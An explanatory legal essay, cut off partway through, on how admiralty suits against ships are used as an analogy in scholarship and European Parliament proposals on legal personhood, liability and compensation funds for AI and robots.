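# The ship as defendant: how legal writing on AI personhood uses admiralty's suit against the vessel

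## How a court sues a ship, and whether that makes the ship a person

Admiralty law covers ships and sea trade, including collisions, salvage, lost cargo and unpaid crews. In countries that took their admiralty law from England, a claimant can sue a ship. The ship's name appears in the title of the case, where a person's or company's name would normally be. An officer of the court seizes, or arrests, the ship, and if nobody pays, the court sells it and divides the money among the claimants. American judges went further and called the ship a person, able to make contracts and commit wrongs of its own. Writers on AI now cite the ship when they ask whether the law could treat an AI system as a person, as Losey (2025) does in *From Ships to Silicon*, and some want courts to arrest an AI much as they arrest a ship. Whether the example supports these arguments depends on what a court does when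 someone sues a ship, and on why judges thought it made sense.

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or duties in law. Human beings have it, and so do companies, which own property, sign contracts and go to court under their own names. A suit *in personam* is brought against a person, who is liable for the judgment with all their assets. A suit *in rem* is brought against a thing, and the winner can collect only from that thing. However, Corcione explains in *Bring the vessel to court* (2013) that an in rem judgment binds everyone with an interest in the thing, including people who took no part in the case and over whom the court has no personal power.

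### From the collision to the court sale

When bad navigation sends one ship into another, the collision itself creates a maritime lien, a claim against the ship at fault that exists before anyone goes to court. The lien arises without the owner's agreement and without the victim taking possession of the ship. It stays with the ship when the owner sells it, and it ranks high when there is too little money to pay everyone. The Federal Court of Australia repeated these two undisputed features in *The Ship "Sam Hawk" v Reiter Petroleum Inc* (2016), a dispute over ship's fuel. Lawyers call the lien inchoate at first, meaning that it exists but only a proceeding against the ship can turn it into money. A claimant who delays too long can lose it.

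The claims that create a lien vary by country. By the end of the nineteenth century English law had settled on a short list: damage done by a ship, salvage, the wages of crew and master, the master's expenses on the ship's behalf, and two old forms of emergency loan against the ship or its cargo. American courts came to recognise a lien for almost every maritime claim.

The next step is arrest, the seizure of the ship by court order to secure the claim. Arrest is useful because ships and cargoes are most of the wealth in sea trade, and they move. The owner may have no other property in the country where the claimant wants to sue, and the claimant may struggle to get permission to serve papers on a defendant abroad, but the ship can be seized while it is in port.

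An owner who appears in the case and posts security, usually a guarantee or bail, can put the ship back to work. In English law, the case then continues as though it had begun in personam, and if the judgment exceeds the security, the claimant can pursue the owner's other assets for the difference. An owner who stays away risks only the ship in that suit. Others with an interest in the ship, such as a bank that holds a mortgage on it, may join the case to protect that interest.

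If nobody posts security, the court can sell the ship, and the claims then attach to the proceeds instead. In England and Australia, the proceeds usually go first to the costs of the arrest and sale, then to the arresting claimant's legal costs up to that point, then to maritime liens, then to mortgages, and then to any other claims the law allows against the ship. Judges can depart from this order where justice demands it. A buyer at a court sale takes the ship free of all these claims. A buyer in a private sale doesn't get this protection and may not learn of a lien until the ship is arrested.

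### A $10 million ship and $14 million of damage

Suppose a negligent crew runs a ship worth $10 million into another vessel and causes $14 million of damage. The owner lives abroad and has no other assets in the country. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the ship sells for its full value and the sale costs nothing.

The victim has the ship arrested, the owner does not appear, and the court sells the ship. The victim receives $10 million, which leaves $4 million of the claim unpaid. The suit against the ship cannot yield more, however clear the fault. A $6 million mortgage on the ship would not reduce the victim's share, because the lien ranks ahead of the mortgage. The bank would get nothing from the sale and would have to pursue the owner for its loan.

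Only the owner can supply the missing $4 million. If the owner appears to defend the ship and is personally liable for the crew's negligence, an English court can enforce the whole $14 million against any of the owner's property within its jurisdiction. If the owner stays away, the victim has to bring a separate suit in personam, probably in the owner's own country. Winning that suit may not bring the victim any more money, because most shipowning countries have long let owners limit their liability. As Anderson notes in *The Sea Corporation* (2023), an American statute of 1851 caps the owner's liability at the value of the ship. The cap does not protect owners from liability for their own fault, but an owner whose only connection with the collision was to employ the crew can often use it, and the victim then cannot recover the $4 million.

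Now suppose that a week after the collision, the owner sold the ship for $10 million to a buyer who did not know about the collision. An ordinary creditor of the seller would have lost any hold on the ship, but the victim's lien survives the sale. The victim can therefore still arrest the ship and collect up to $10 million, either from a court sale or from the security that the buyer posts to prevent one. The buyer, who did nothing wrong, has in effect paid for the ship twice and must try to recover the money from the seller. The buyer does not owe the other $4 million; if anyone does, it is the old owner.

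### Wrongdoer or means of pressure

Taking an innocent buyer's ship to pay for a stranger's negligence calls for some explanation. Judges have offered two main ones.

On the personification theory, the ship itself is the wrongdoer and the defendant, so it remains liable when its owner changes, just as a company still owes its debts when its shares change hands. Corcione opens with the best-known statement of the theory, from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Tucker v. Alexandroff* (1902). The Court said that a ship is a "mere congeries of wood and iron" until its launch, when it receives a name and a personality. From then on, it can make contracts and is individually liable for its obligations.

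On the procedural theory, suing the ship is only a way to reach its owner or the owner's property. Arrest grew out of an old method of dealing with defendants who refused to come to court, in which the court seized something they valued and waited for them to appear. The English case usually cited for this view is *The Dictator* (1892), which explains why an owner who appears becomes personally answerable. Foreign practice also gives the theory some support. Corcione points out that civil-law countries such as France have no action in rem. Their courts routinely hold ships as security and treat them like any other property of the debtor, so a court can seize a ship without regarding it as a person.

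The procedural theory holds that the suit is really against whoever is liable, so it does not easily explain why a court can take the ship from an innocent buyer. Lord Atkin raised this difficulty in 1922, and English courts have never fully resolved it. Seamen's wages are just as hard to explain. In *The Castlegate* (1893), Lord Watson said that the crew's lien attaches to the ship independently of any personal obligation of the owner, so long as they earned the wages on board. The Federal Court of Australia also cites *The Ferret* (1883), which concerned wages that seamen earned while working for a man who was trying to steal the ship. It is hard to describe a lien for those wages as a way to collect the owner's debt.

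Another explanation needs neither a person nor an absent owner. A lien may just be a property right that takes away part of the owner's interest, much as a mortgage does. A mortgage can also outlast the sale of a house, without making the house a debtor. The Australian judges describe the lien in roughly these terms, as a charge or "hypothecation" (a pledge of property that leaves the owner in possession). This largely explains why the lien binds an innocent buyer, but not why the law creates the charge when the owner has done nothing wrong. The judges justified that on policy grounds. In 1880 one English judge, Brett, called the rule "a severe law" and guessed that it arose because injured people had such trouble getting a remedy any other way.

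### Two accidents under New York pilots

The theory a court adopts can determine who gets paid, as it did in two American cases about harbour pilots, the local navigators who guide ships in and out of port. New York law required the master of a foreign ship to take a licensed pilot, and to pay the fee even if he refused one.

On 15 July 1863 the British steamship *China*, outward bound for Liverpool, ran into the brig *Kentucky* outside Sandy Hook and sank it. The pilot had given grossly bad orders and the crew had obeyed them. When the brig's owners sued the steamship, the steamship's owners replied that they were not liable for the pilot's mistakes because the law had forced them to take him. In *The China*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1868, Justice Swayne held the ship liable. The owners' argument assumed that a ship is liable for a pilot's mistakes for the same reason that an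 employer is liable for an employee's, but Swayne said that maritime law has a different source. The collision had put a lien on the ship, and the ship would carry that lien "into whosesoever hands it may come".

On 10 December 1892 a French liner, *La Bretagne*, struck a pier in New York harbour and did more than $13,000 of damage. Again the ship had a compulsory pilot, and only the pilot was at fault. This time the pier's owner sued the shipping company, and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901) that at common law a shipowner is not liable for the negligence of a pilot the law required the ship to take, because the pilot is not the owner's servant.

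The pier's owner could not have sued the ship, because admiralty courts could not then hear claims for damage on land. The two cases are therefore a slightly imperfect comparison, since the courts differed as well as the defendants. But the U.S. Supreme Court saw no conflict between its two rulings. It quoted its explanation in an earlier case that the *China* was "herself considered as the wrongdoer", and it quoted the dissenting judges in that earlier case, who thought that even an admiralty suit would probably have failed against the owner personally. Under the American rulings, if the $10 million ship had a compulsory pilot aboard, the claimant could recover $10 million from the ship but would have no claim on the owner for the rest.

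An English court of the period would have awarded nothing against either the ship or its owner. In English law their liabilities were, in Swayne's phrase, "convertible terms", so a compulsory pilot's fault excused both. The personification theory therefore affected whether damages were awarded in such a case.

Still, Swayne's opinion in *The China* relies much less on the ship's personality than later quotations from it suggest. Much of it is about who can pay. Swayne wrote that a remedy against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", and that the worse the accident, the less likely the pilot could cover it. He added that the pilot works for the ship's benefit and is paid by its owner. He also said openly that the loss would fall on the steamship's owners, who had chosen to send it into New York waters, rather than on the owners of the innocent brig. Justices Clifford and Field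 reached the same result more simply. They thought that a law which lets a master pay the fee and sail without a pilot does not really compel him to take one. The dissenters whom the Court quoted in 1901 remarked that the ruling matched continental authority, which suggests that a legal system can make the ship pay in such a case without an action in rem or a theory of ships as persons.

### The House of Lords discards the fiction

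The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected personification in October 1997 in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*. Ten years earlier, the *Indian Grace* was carrying 850 tonnes of munitions from Sweden to the Indian government when fire broke out in the hold. The crew put out the fire, but 51 shells, worth about £9,000, were not delivered. The Indian government sued for those shells in Cochin and won. It also sued in rem in England, claiming that the heat had ruined the rest of the cargo, and arrested another ship belonging to the same owner.

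A British statute bars anyone who has already won a judgment abroad from suing again in England on the same cause of action against the same party. India argued that the parties were different, because it had sued a shipping company in Cochin and was suing a ship in England. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal and then the House of Lords sided with the company. Lord Steyn, with whom the other four judges agreed, compared legal fictions to scaffolding, which is useful during construction and easy to take down afterwards. He reasoned that treating the ship as the defendant had once helped the Admiralty Court defend its jurisdiction, but served no purpose after the court reforms of the 1870s. He held that an action in rem is an action against the owners from the moment the claimant serves the writ.

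As in New York, the case depended on whether the ship and its owner were one party or two, though here the claimant argued that they were two. The facts fit the personification theory poorly, because the arrested ship had carried none of the munitions. If ships are wrongdoers, the wrong ship was arrested, and the arrest made sense only as a way to reach the company.

Critics sharply attacked the decision for not explaining maritime liens, a gap Lord Steyn had partly conceded by putting them "to one side" as a separate and complex subject. Teare, in *The Admiralty Action in Rem and the House of Lords*, objected that the ruling overturned a century of settled analysis and still could not explain the action's most striking feature, that it survives a change of owner. Corcione agrees and argues that, until another court decides otherwise, the ruling should govern only the statute on second lawsuits.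 Other commentators were relieved to see the fiction go, and Corcione quotes one who had always found it "faintly absurd". The criticism seems right as far as it goes. The House of Lords showed that English courts can identify the parties without treating the ship as a person, but it did not explain what a lien on an innocent buyer's ship is, if it is not a claim against the ship.

### What the American ship can and cannot do

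According to Corcione, the United States is now virtually alone in keeping the personification doctrine. In practice, American law differs most from that of other countries on ordinary commercial debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Declining Jurisdiction Following Arrest* notes that an American statute gives a lien to those who supply a ship even if neither its owner nor its master was a party to the contract. In the *Sam Hawk* dispute, the ship took on fuel in Istanbul under a contract between a fuel trader and a charterer, a company that had hired the ship for a period. The owner's agent had given notice that the owner accepted no liability. The trader's terms provided that American law would decide whether it had a lien, but the Federal Court of Australia did not accept this choice of law and set aside the ship's arrest.

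Even in America, the ship is a person only in a limited sense. It can owe money, and a court can sell it to pay what it owes, but it cannot sue in its own name. Anderson cites an 1869 Supreme Court decision that turned away a steamboat that had tried to bring its own proceeding. Courts sometimes describe a fishing permit or freight money as belonging to the ship so that the ship's creditors can reach it. If legal personhood means the ability to hold rights or duties, the American ship qualifies, but it has almost only duties, and those extend only up to its own value. This status is usually called limited-purpose legal personhood, which means having only the rights and duties needed for a stated purpose, in this case the payment of claims.

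Anderson thinks the status amounted to more than this. For centuries, when few businesses could become corporations, merchants pooled their money in ships, and maritime law gave those ventures most of what a corporation later offered: a legal identity apart from the owners, limited liability, shares that an owner could sell without the others' consent, and a single manager, the master. The maritime lien also provided what economists call entity shielding. It put the ship's creditors ahead of its owners' personal creditors, so that one owner's private debts could not ruin the venture, and co-owners could not have achieved this by contract among themselves. Anderson says the ship and the corporation developed separately in answer to the same commercial needs, which he takes as evidence that their shared features were useful. He also finds the ship better than the corporation in one respect,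 since maritime law ranks accident victims ahead of lenders and suppliers who chose to give credit. Anderson makes a strong case that the arrangement was useful but a weaker one for personhood, because by his own account most of the benefits came from the lien, a device of property law.

In *Normative Transplants*, Leshem (2026) focuses less on what the ship's personhood did than on where judges found it, which she traces to literature and culture. Sailors and poets had personified ships long before American judges carried the idea into law in the nineteenth century. She calls this a "normative transplant", the migration of a concept from one set of norms to another, and notes that influential twentieth-century judges traced the idea to religion. Her account fits the language of *Tucker*, where the court described the launch as a baptism, better than it fits *The China*, where Swayne traced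 the rule to the commercial customs of the Middle Ages and worried about the pilot's ability to pay.

Leshem also argues that calling a ship's personhood "fictional" makes a normative claim as well as a descriptive one. Lord Steyn's speech supports this. His remark that the ship as defendant "was always a fiction" sounds purely descriptive, but it was part of the reason the Indian government could not sue for the rest of its cargo.

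## Ships as an example in the case for computers as legal persons, 1972 to 2011

Ships became an example in the wider debate about legal persons through *Should Trees Have Standing?* (Stone, 1972), which proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans and rivers. Stone expected readers to find the idea absurd, so he began with a history of rights that had once seemed unthinkable, such as those of children, women and Black Americans. He added that lawyers already dealt every day with non-human right-holders, such as trusts, corporations, cities and nation-states. He wrote that ships "have long had an independent jural life", meaning an existence of their own in law.

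Stone's example, in a footnote, is the brig *Malek Adhel*, which the United States government seized and sold for piracy although its owners had known nothing about the crime. Justice Story rejected their objection in 1844, quoting an earlier opinion in which Chief Justice Marshall had described such a case as one about "an offense committed by the vessel". Stone offers ships as holders of rights, but this ship had none. The court treated it as the offender, and its owners lost their property. A river with the same status could be sued over a flood but could not sue a polluter, which is the reverse of what Stone wanted. The case does support his broader point that courts had already accepted some very odd legal persons.

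In another footnote, Stone left readers to work out how his analysis might apply to other things without rights, including "humanoids" and computers. Twenty years later, the American law professor Lawrence Solum took up the question and credited Stone as the first legal thinker he knew of to raise it.

### Gray's doubt and Solum's tree

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. He mentions ships in one sentence, in a short list with Roman temples and medieval church buildings. He writes that in admiralty a ship "becomes the subject of a proceeding in rem" and a court can find it "guilty". He cites Stone and the legal theorist John Chipman Gray's 1909 book *The Nature and Sources of the Law* for this.

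Solum also took from Gray the definition of a legal person as "a subject of legal rights and duties". On this definition, asking whether an AI is a legal person means asking whether it can and should have some particular set of rights and duties. The set varies between legal persons, as it does between a company and a human being, so the fact that a ship can owe damages doesn't show what rights an AI can or should have.

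Gray himself distrusted the idea of things as persons. He saw little point in giving a legal duty to a thing that could not understand it or act on it, and he thought that calling something a person was a fiction unless it had intelligence and will. Solum replied in a footnote that making a tree liable for the damage done by a falling branch would give somebody a reason to have the tree trimmed, even though the tree would learn nothing.

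That reply fits ships fairly well, because an owner who could lose a $10 million ship has a good reason to hire a careful crew. But the threat works only because the ship is worth money. If a computer program had nothing a court could take that its owner would miss, making the program liable would not make the owner more careful.

Solum imagined software that gradually takes over a trust's investments, payments and correspondence, until someone setting up a new trust decides to do without the human trustee. One objection to letting an AI serve as trustee is that a trustee who breaches a duty must make good the loss, and an AI might have no means of doing so. Solum assumed for the sake of argument that a company owned the hardware and software. A ship also has an owner, but a court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds.

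### Widgets and a reason for personhood

Allen and Widdison (1996), in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, brought the ship into a practical dispute about online trade. They imagined a buyer who asks a merchant's computer for the price of widgets. The computer calculates a price with a formula it developed itself, accepts the order, arranges delivery and debits the buyer's account. The merchant never learns of the sale. A contract normally requires two parties who agree on terms and intend to be bound. The computer cannot be a party because it is not a legal person, and the merchant never had this sale in mind.

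One solution would be to make the computer a legal person. Allen and Widdison noted that contract law already recognised many kinds of legal person, and they listed ships first, ahead of corporations. No single principle determines which entities must or cannot be legal persons, so they concluded that, from this perspective at least, "there is no bar on treating computers as persons". They then asked whether there was any positive reason to do so.

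Allen and Widdison considered three possible reasons for treating a computer as a legal person. The first, moral entitlement, did not apply, because the aim was to protect people who trade through computers, and the computer had no interest of its own in the sale. The second, social reality, was stronger. If people came to regard the computer as the one making the deal, as they already said that a chess computer plays chess, courts would come under pressure to do the same. The third was convenience, which Allen and Widdison illustrated with ships. They pointed out that nobody thinks ships morally deserve personhood and that few people think ships have personalities outside the law. Courts treat ships as persons because this "performs a valuable legal purpose in a convenient and relatively inexpensive manner".

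Computers did poorly on the same test. It was unclear whether the person would be the hardware or the software, which might be spread over several sites and maintained by different people. Like a company register, a register of computers could fix this by recording each computer's name and signature and a trader responsible for it. But registration costs money. A company gets limited liability and a continuous legal existence in return, whereas the owner of a registered computer would get only enforceable contracts. Traders could get those more cheaply by agreeing among themselves to honour whatever their computers arranged.

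In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an American appeal court had already decided a dispute over a computer-issued notice without treating the computer as a legal person. A driver whose insurance had lapsed killed a pedestrian, then asked the insurer to restore the policy retroactively. The insurer's clerks could not enter the accident into its computer, which sent him a notice that he was covered. The court treated the mistakes as those of the insurer's staff and held the insurer to the notice.

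For the near future, Allen and Widdison favoured relaxing the rule on intention, so that a merchant who makes a computer available to buyers would be bound by its sales, much as people are bound by contracts they sign without reading. They thought personhood might become appropriate later, once traders treated computers as independent participants. People now cite the ship as a precedent for computer personhood, but Allen and Widdison also used it as a standard of usefulness that the computers of 1996 did not meet.

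### Five ways to handle a contract made by software

Eight years later, Samir Chopra, of Brooklyn College's computer science department, and Laurence White, who worked for Britain's financial regulator, took up the contract problem. *Artificial Agents* (Chopra and White 2004) compared five solutions. They used "artificial agent" to mean software that acts for a person or company, and "operator" to mean that person or company.

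The simplest solution treats the software as a mere tool, so everything it does, including its mistakes, counts as the operator's own act. This is stricter than the rule for employers of human agents. Most legislation proposed at the time took this approach.

Another solution uses the unilateral offer, a promise that anyone can accept by doing what it asks, such as by entering a competition. The operator promises to honour the software's contracts, and a customer accepts by dealing with the software. The objective theory of intention leads to much the same result, because a court asks what the customer could reasonably believe the operator had agreed to, regardless of what the operator actually thought. The Canadian scholar Ian Kerr had objected that both solutions fail once software sets terms by itself, because operators cannot intend terms they have never seen. Chopra and White replied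 that autonomous behaviour can be predictable, as when a good employee makes many decisions alone without surprising the employer. In their view, these solutions fail only when software behaves so erratically that no reasonable customer would think the operator had agreed.

A more radical solution applies the law of agency, under which an agent's contracts bind the person it acts for. The software's contracts would bind its operator if they fell within the authority that the operator had given the software, or had let customers believe it had. Chopra and White answered the objection that only a person can be an agent by noting that Roman slaves could make contracts for their masters without being legal persons. This precedent supports their argument better than the ship does, because it shows that a contract can be valid even if whoever negotiated it was not a legal person. They conceded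 that the usual requirement of a sound mind would need some adjustment for software.

The most radical solution would make the software a legal person. To see what this would add, suppose that a wholesaler tells its program to sell a part for at least $100, the going price, but the program makes a contract to sell 1,000 for $60 each. Either the wholesaler sells the parts for $40,000 less than they are worth, or the buyer loses a $40,000 bargain.

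| Solution | Who bears the $40,000 |
|---|---|
| Mere tool | The wholesaler, who may be able to recover it from the program's designer |
| Unilateral offer or objective intention | The wholesaler, if the buyer could reasonably believe it would accept $60; otherwise the buyer |
| Agency law | The wholesaler, if it let buyers believe the program could agree to $60; otherwise the buyer, who may have a claim against the designer but cannot sue the program |
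| Legal personhood | As under agency law, except that the buyer can also sue the program, which might then sue its designer |

Personhood makes a difference only when the program exceeds its authority and the wholesaler's conduct gave the buyer no good reason to believe it was authorized. The buyer can then sue the program for $40,000. Chopra and White thought this a small gain, since people rarely sue human agents on this ground. The right to sue is also worthless unless the program has money. They noted that civil-law countries connect personhood with a patrimony, the assets from which creditors can collect, and suggested that software might build one by working for its users. Kurki (2019) similarly argues in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* that an AI can be liable for accidents only if it can own property.

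A program can also have many copies. If they work together and one of them sells the parts too cheaply, the buyer may not know whether to sue that copy or the whole group. Earlier writers had proposed a "Turing register" of software agents and the people behind them, modelled on company registers. Chopra and White mentioned the idea but also reported Kerr's warning that it might cost more than it was worth, a doubt Allen and Widdison had also raised.

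They concluded that contracts made by software did not require personhood. They left it to economists to decide whether operators or customers should bear the cost of erratic software, but expected the tool approach to survive for some time because it was convenient and fair. Writers in this debate mostly remember the article for its openness to machine personhood, so this conclusion is easy to miss.

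### The ship in Chopra and White's article

The ship appears early in the article as evidence that a legal person need not be human. Chopra and White wrote that English admiralty law treats a ship as "a legal person capable of being sued ...". This was doubtful in 2004, because the House of Lords had rejected that view seven years earlier in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*.

The sentence also mentions temples and idols and ends with references to a 1998 law review article by Jane Nosworthy and to Allen and Widdison, who wrote before the House of Lords ruled. Allen and Widdison had cited a textbook on legal theory for their list of legal persons. Solum had relied on Gray and Stone, and Stone had relied on an American forfeiture. The ship example thus came into the debate about computers mainly from general writing on legal persons, and none of these authors cited an English shipping case for it.

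Chopra and White could have avoided the problem by citing American law, which still personifies ships. One such legal system is enough for their argument. But their example would then be a doctrine that almost no other country keeps, and it would seem less like settled legal wisdom.

Chopra and White mentioned ships again in the article when they discussed what might qualify software for personhood with constitutional rights. They did not think software should have to pass something like the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. They argued that companies, ships and temples are legal persons even though these "do not exhibit intelligence of their own" and merely have intelligent humans associated with them.

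The ship example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that legal persons must be intelligent. American courts let claimants sue ships for reasons unrelated to the ships' abilities, so the example also gives no reason to treat sophisticated software differently from simple software. By that standard, a vending machine has as good a claim to personhood as a program that negotiates its own prices. Chopra and White therefore needed other criteria to distinguish the two, and discussed several, including whether software could control money, respond to the threat of punishment and know right from wrong.

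They made a bolder prediction about the distant future, writing that in a society where artificial agents held great executive power, denying them personhood would be at best a "chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us". Neither the ship example nor the contract problem supports that prediction, which depends on what such agents would be like and how people would live with them.

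### Dependent and independent legal personality

Chopra and White expanded the article into a book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which covers contracts, knowledge and liability for accidents and ends with a chapter on personhood. That chapter distinguishes dependent legal persons, which must act through others as a company acts through its directors and employees, from independent ones, which can act for themselves as most adults can. By this definition, a ship in American law is a dependent legal person, because people must sail it, hire its lawyers and post security for its release.

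In the book's introduction, which Chopra (2012) quotes in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, he and White say that artificial agents could in principle meet the conditions for either status, though the conditions are quite different. At the end of the chapter, in a passage Chopra reproduces in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, they say that people might come to treat artificial agents as legal persons "for reasons of expedience". A legislature would then have to weigh practical matters, such as whether operators could give their agents enough capital, whether to set up a register or require insurance, and what lawsuits involving the agents would cost. It would also have to consider whether existing law could produce the same results without creating new legal persons.

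Independent legal personality might have to wait until artificial agents have more advanced abilities. Chopra and White thought an agent would have a strong case for it if the agent were an intentional system, roughly one whose behaviour people could best explain by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Rich relationships with people, such as a care robot or companion might have, would strengthen the case. They did not require consciousness, because they saw personhood as more a matter of social roles than of any hidden essence. Companies and ships can therefore show that dependent personality is workable, but they provide little evidence about when a machine should be free to act in law for itself.

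The University of Michigan's page for the book describes it as "arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent". Chopra objected to that reading in a 2012 online symposium, where he complained that most respondents had gone straight to the speculative last chapter. He wrote that the book proposed treating software as a legal agent without personhood, which would give the same results for contracts, and waiting on personhood until artificial agents had a much larger place in social and economic life. In a 2013 talk summarised by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in *Personhood Beyond the Human*, he still suggested that a form of dependent legal personality might, in some cases, be available to artificial agents under existing law.

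### From "could" to "should"

The argument from ships to computers is that some courts treat a ship as a legal person, and a ship is neither human nor intelligent, so a legal person need not be either. One real example is enough to refute the claim that a machine, by definition, cannot be a legal person. The company is a more familiar example, but a sceptic can reply, as Gray did, that a company is really a set of relations among the people who own and manage it. Ships add to the argument mainly because it is harder to say this of a ship, which would still be there if its owners and crew all left.

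Kurki would dispute even this use of such examples. He argues that idols and rivers are not legal persons even when courts declare that they are, so a judge who calls a ship a person does not necessarily make it one. This objection applies more to calling ships persons than to holding them liable. American courts did hold ships liable for accidents when their owners were not, and a legislature could create a similar liability for software without calling the software a person.

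Whether it should do so depends on what the liability would achieve. The ship rule helped victims who could not reach the owner but could find a valuable piece of the owner's property in port. The merchant in Allen and Widdison's example chose to sell by computer and keeps the profits. If courts recognise the contract, a disappointed buyer can sue the merchant in the ordinary way and does not need the computer to be a legal person. The case for personhood would be stronger if operators were hard to trace or if software held substantial funds of its own, but it would then depend on those facts, and its proponents would have to show that personhood worked better than holding the operator liable.

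Stone later drew the same distinction. In *Should Trees Have Standing? Revisited*, he argued that giving legal consideration to things that feel nothing poses no logical difficulty, but that one must still ask whether it is wise. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) takes a similar position on AI. He accepts that legal systems have long extended personhood beyond humans, sometimes for practical reasons such as accountability and sometimes because of an entity's moral worth or autonomy. He thinks neither kind of reason yet justifies extending it to AI.

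## Electronic persons, compulsory insurance and compensation funds in Europe, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 the debate about legal personhood for machines moved from law journals to a parliament. On 31 May the Luxembourg politician Mady Delvaux presented a draft resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), to her colleagues on the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The draft covered topics from drones to care homes and suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons". The full Parliament adopted an amended version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. The vote was 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

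The resolution changed no law. In the European Union, only the Commission, its executive, can normally propose legislation. The Parliament can ask it for a proposal, as it did here, but the Commission may decline. On electronic persons, the Parliament asked the Commission only to study the idea along with several others.

### How the draft changed

Delvaux argued that liability law had a gap. Existing rules hold a manufacturer, owner or user liable if they could have foreseen and avoided the harm. The EU's product liability directive of 1985 makes a producer liable without proof of negligence, but the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A robot that learns from experience might hurt someone in a way that nobody foresaw and that no defect explains. Delvaux concluded that the law needed new rules on how a machine itself could be "partly or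 entirely" responsible.

Her draft also proposed that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties should bear. That rule would have widened the gap, because each reduction in a human's share of the liability would leave more of the damage for someone or something else to pay, such as an electronic person with its own money.

The European Parliament reversed this rule in the final text, stating that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's capacity to learn or act alone. It added that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". Electronic persons remained among the ideas to study, but only "in the long run". They would have a duty to make good any damage, but not the "specific rights" that Delvaux had first proposed for them. According to *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017), Delvaux stressed in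 the debate before the vote that robots are not human beings and that nobody was proposing to treat them as such.

Fortune (2016) reported that the VDMA, a German engineering association whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, found the draft too complicated and too early. In the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), three committee members proposed text saying that researchers and innovators feared a liability framework might hinder innovation at that stage. The final text does not include that statement.

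The resolution also covered less than its later reputation suggests. Its proposed definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support" but made the ability to learn optional. A delivery robot could qualify, but a program that trades shares or answers questions on a website probably would not.

### The six ideas in paragraph 59

The proposals on payment are in paragraph 59, where the Parliament listed six possible solutions for the Commission to examine.

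The first was compulsory insurance, under which producers or owners would have to insure against the damage their robots might cause, as car owners already do. Delvaux had proposed this for robots in general, but the final version limited it to specific categories "where relevant and necessary". The resolution's annex recommended in stronger terms that an obligatory scheme "should be established".

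The second was a compensation fund, a pool of money paid in beforehand for people whose losses no insurance covers. In Delvaux's draft the fund could also make investments, accept donations and receive payments that robots earned for their services. Members struck out these extra functions but left in the words "not only" that introduced them, so the adopted text calls for a fund that would "not only" compensate victims but lists no other function.

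Under the third idea, a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a fund, or joined in buying insurance, could have limited liability. The draft explained that victims could claim for property damage only up to the amount in the fund, but that claims for other harm, such as injury, would have no such limit. The final text dropped this explanation but kept, elsewhere, the principle that the law should not restrict compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a machine caused it.

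Under the fourth item, the Commission was to consider whether there should be one general fund for all smart robots or a separate fund for each category, and whether contributors should pay once, when a robot went on sale, or throughout its working life. The fifth item was a public register in which each robot would have a number. Anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the contributors and the limit on claims for property damage. This resembles the register of software agents that Chopra and White discussed in 2004.

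Electronic personhood was the last of the six ideas, and the other five do not depend on it. When a car injures a pedestrian, the driver's insurer can pay without anyone treating the car as a person. A victim could likewise use a robot's registration number to find an insurer or a fund. Electronic personhood would only add a defendant, whose money would have to come from the same people who pay for the insurance or the fund.

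### A fund of €3 million and an accident of €5 million

Ships played no visible part in the Parliament's reasoning. Delvaux's draft never mentions them, the resolution mentions vessels and ferries only in a list of vehicles that might become autonomous, and neither text cites admiralty law. The comparison between AI and ships comes from legal scholars such as Chopra and White.

The two designs differ in where the money comes from. A court can sell a ship to pay the claim, whether or not the owner planned for an accident. Most robots are worth far less than the harm they could do, so selling one would cover little of it. Somebody therefore has to decide how much money to set aside for victims beforehand, and who will provide it.

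Suppose the owners of 10,000 warehouse robots each pay €300 into a fund, giving it €3 million. One robot then starts a fire that causes €5 million of damage. Its owner is liable, uninsured and able to pay, and the cap works as Delvaux's draft described. The kind of damage determines who bears the remaining €2 million.

| Damage | Fund pays | Owner pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million to property | €3 million | Nothing | €2 million |
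| €5 million for injuries | €3 million | €2 million | Nothing |
| €3.5 million to property and €1.5 million for injuries, with injury claims paid first | €3 million | Nothing | €2 million |
| The same damage, with property claims paid first | €3 million | €1.5 million | €500,000 |

The last two rows differ because injured people can still claim against the owner when the fund is empty, but people who lost property cannot. In this example, paying the injured first saves the owner €1.5 million at the expense of those who lost property, even though it looks humane. The draft did not set the order of payment. Maritime law has rules for this because a ship's creditors also compete for a limited sum.

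In every row the fund is empty afterwards, so the next victim gets nothing from it until the owners pay in again. Contributions of €500 would have covered this accident but not a second one. The cap on a shipowner's liability also leaves victims short, but it rises with the value of the ship, whereas the robot owners' cap would depend on a fee set by a legislature or regulator.

Making the robot an electronic person would not change any figure in the table. If claims could be paid only from the robot's own assets, the victims would be much worse off, since they would share its €300 contribution and whatever the damaged machine sold for.

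### Objections to personhood

Before the Parliament voted, its Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned a study from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, who finished it in October 2016. The study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans 2016), opposed electronic persons. She argued that if a human being acts for the electronic person, as directors act for a company, the law uses a sophisticated device to reach a "pointless result". If no human being does, the robot must take part in legal life by itself, which she thought impossible for a machine without consciousness or a will of its own.

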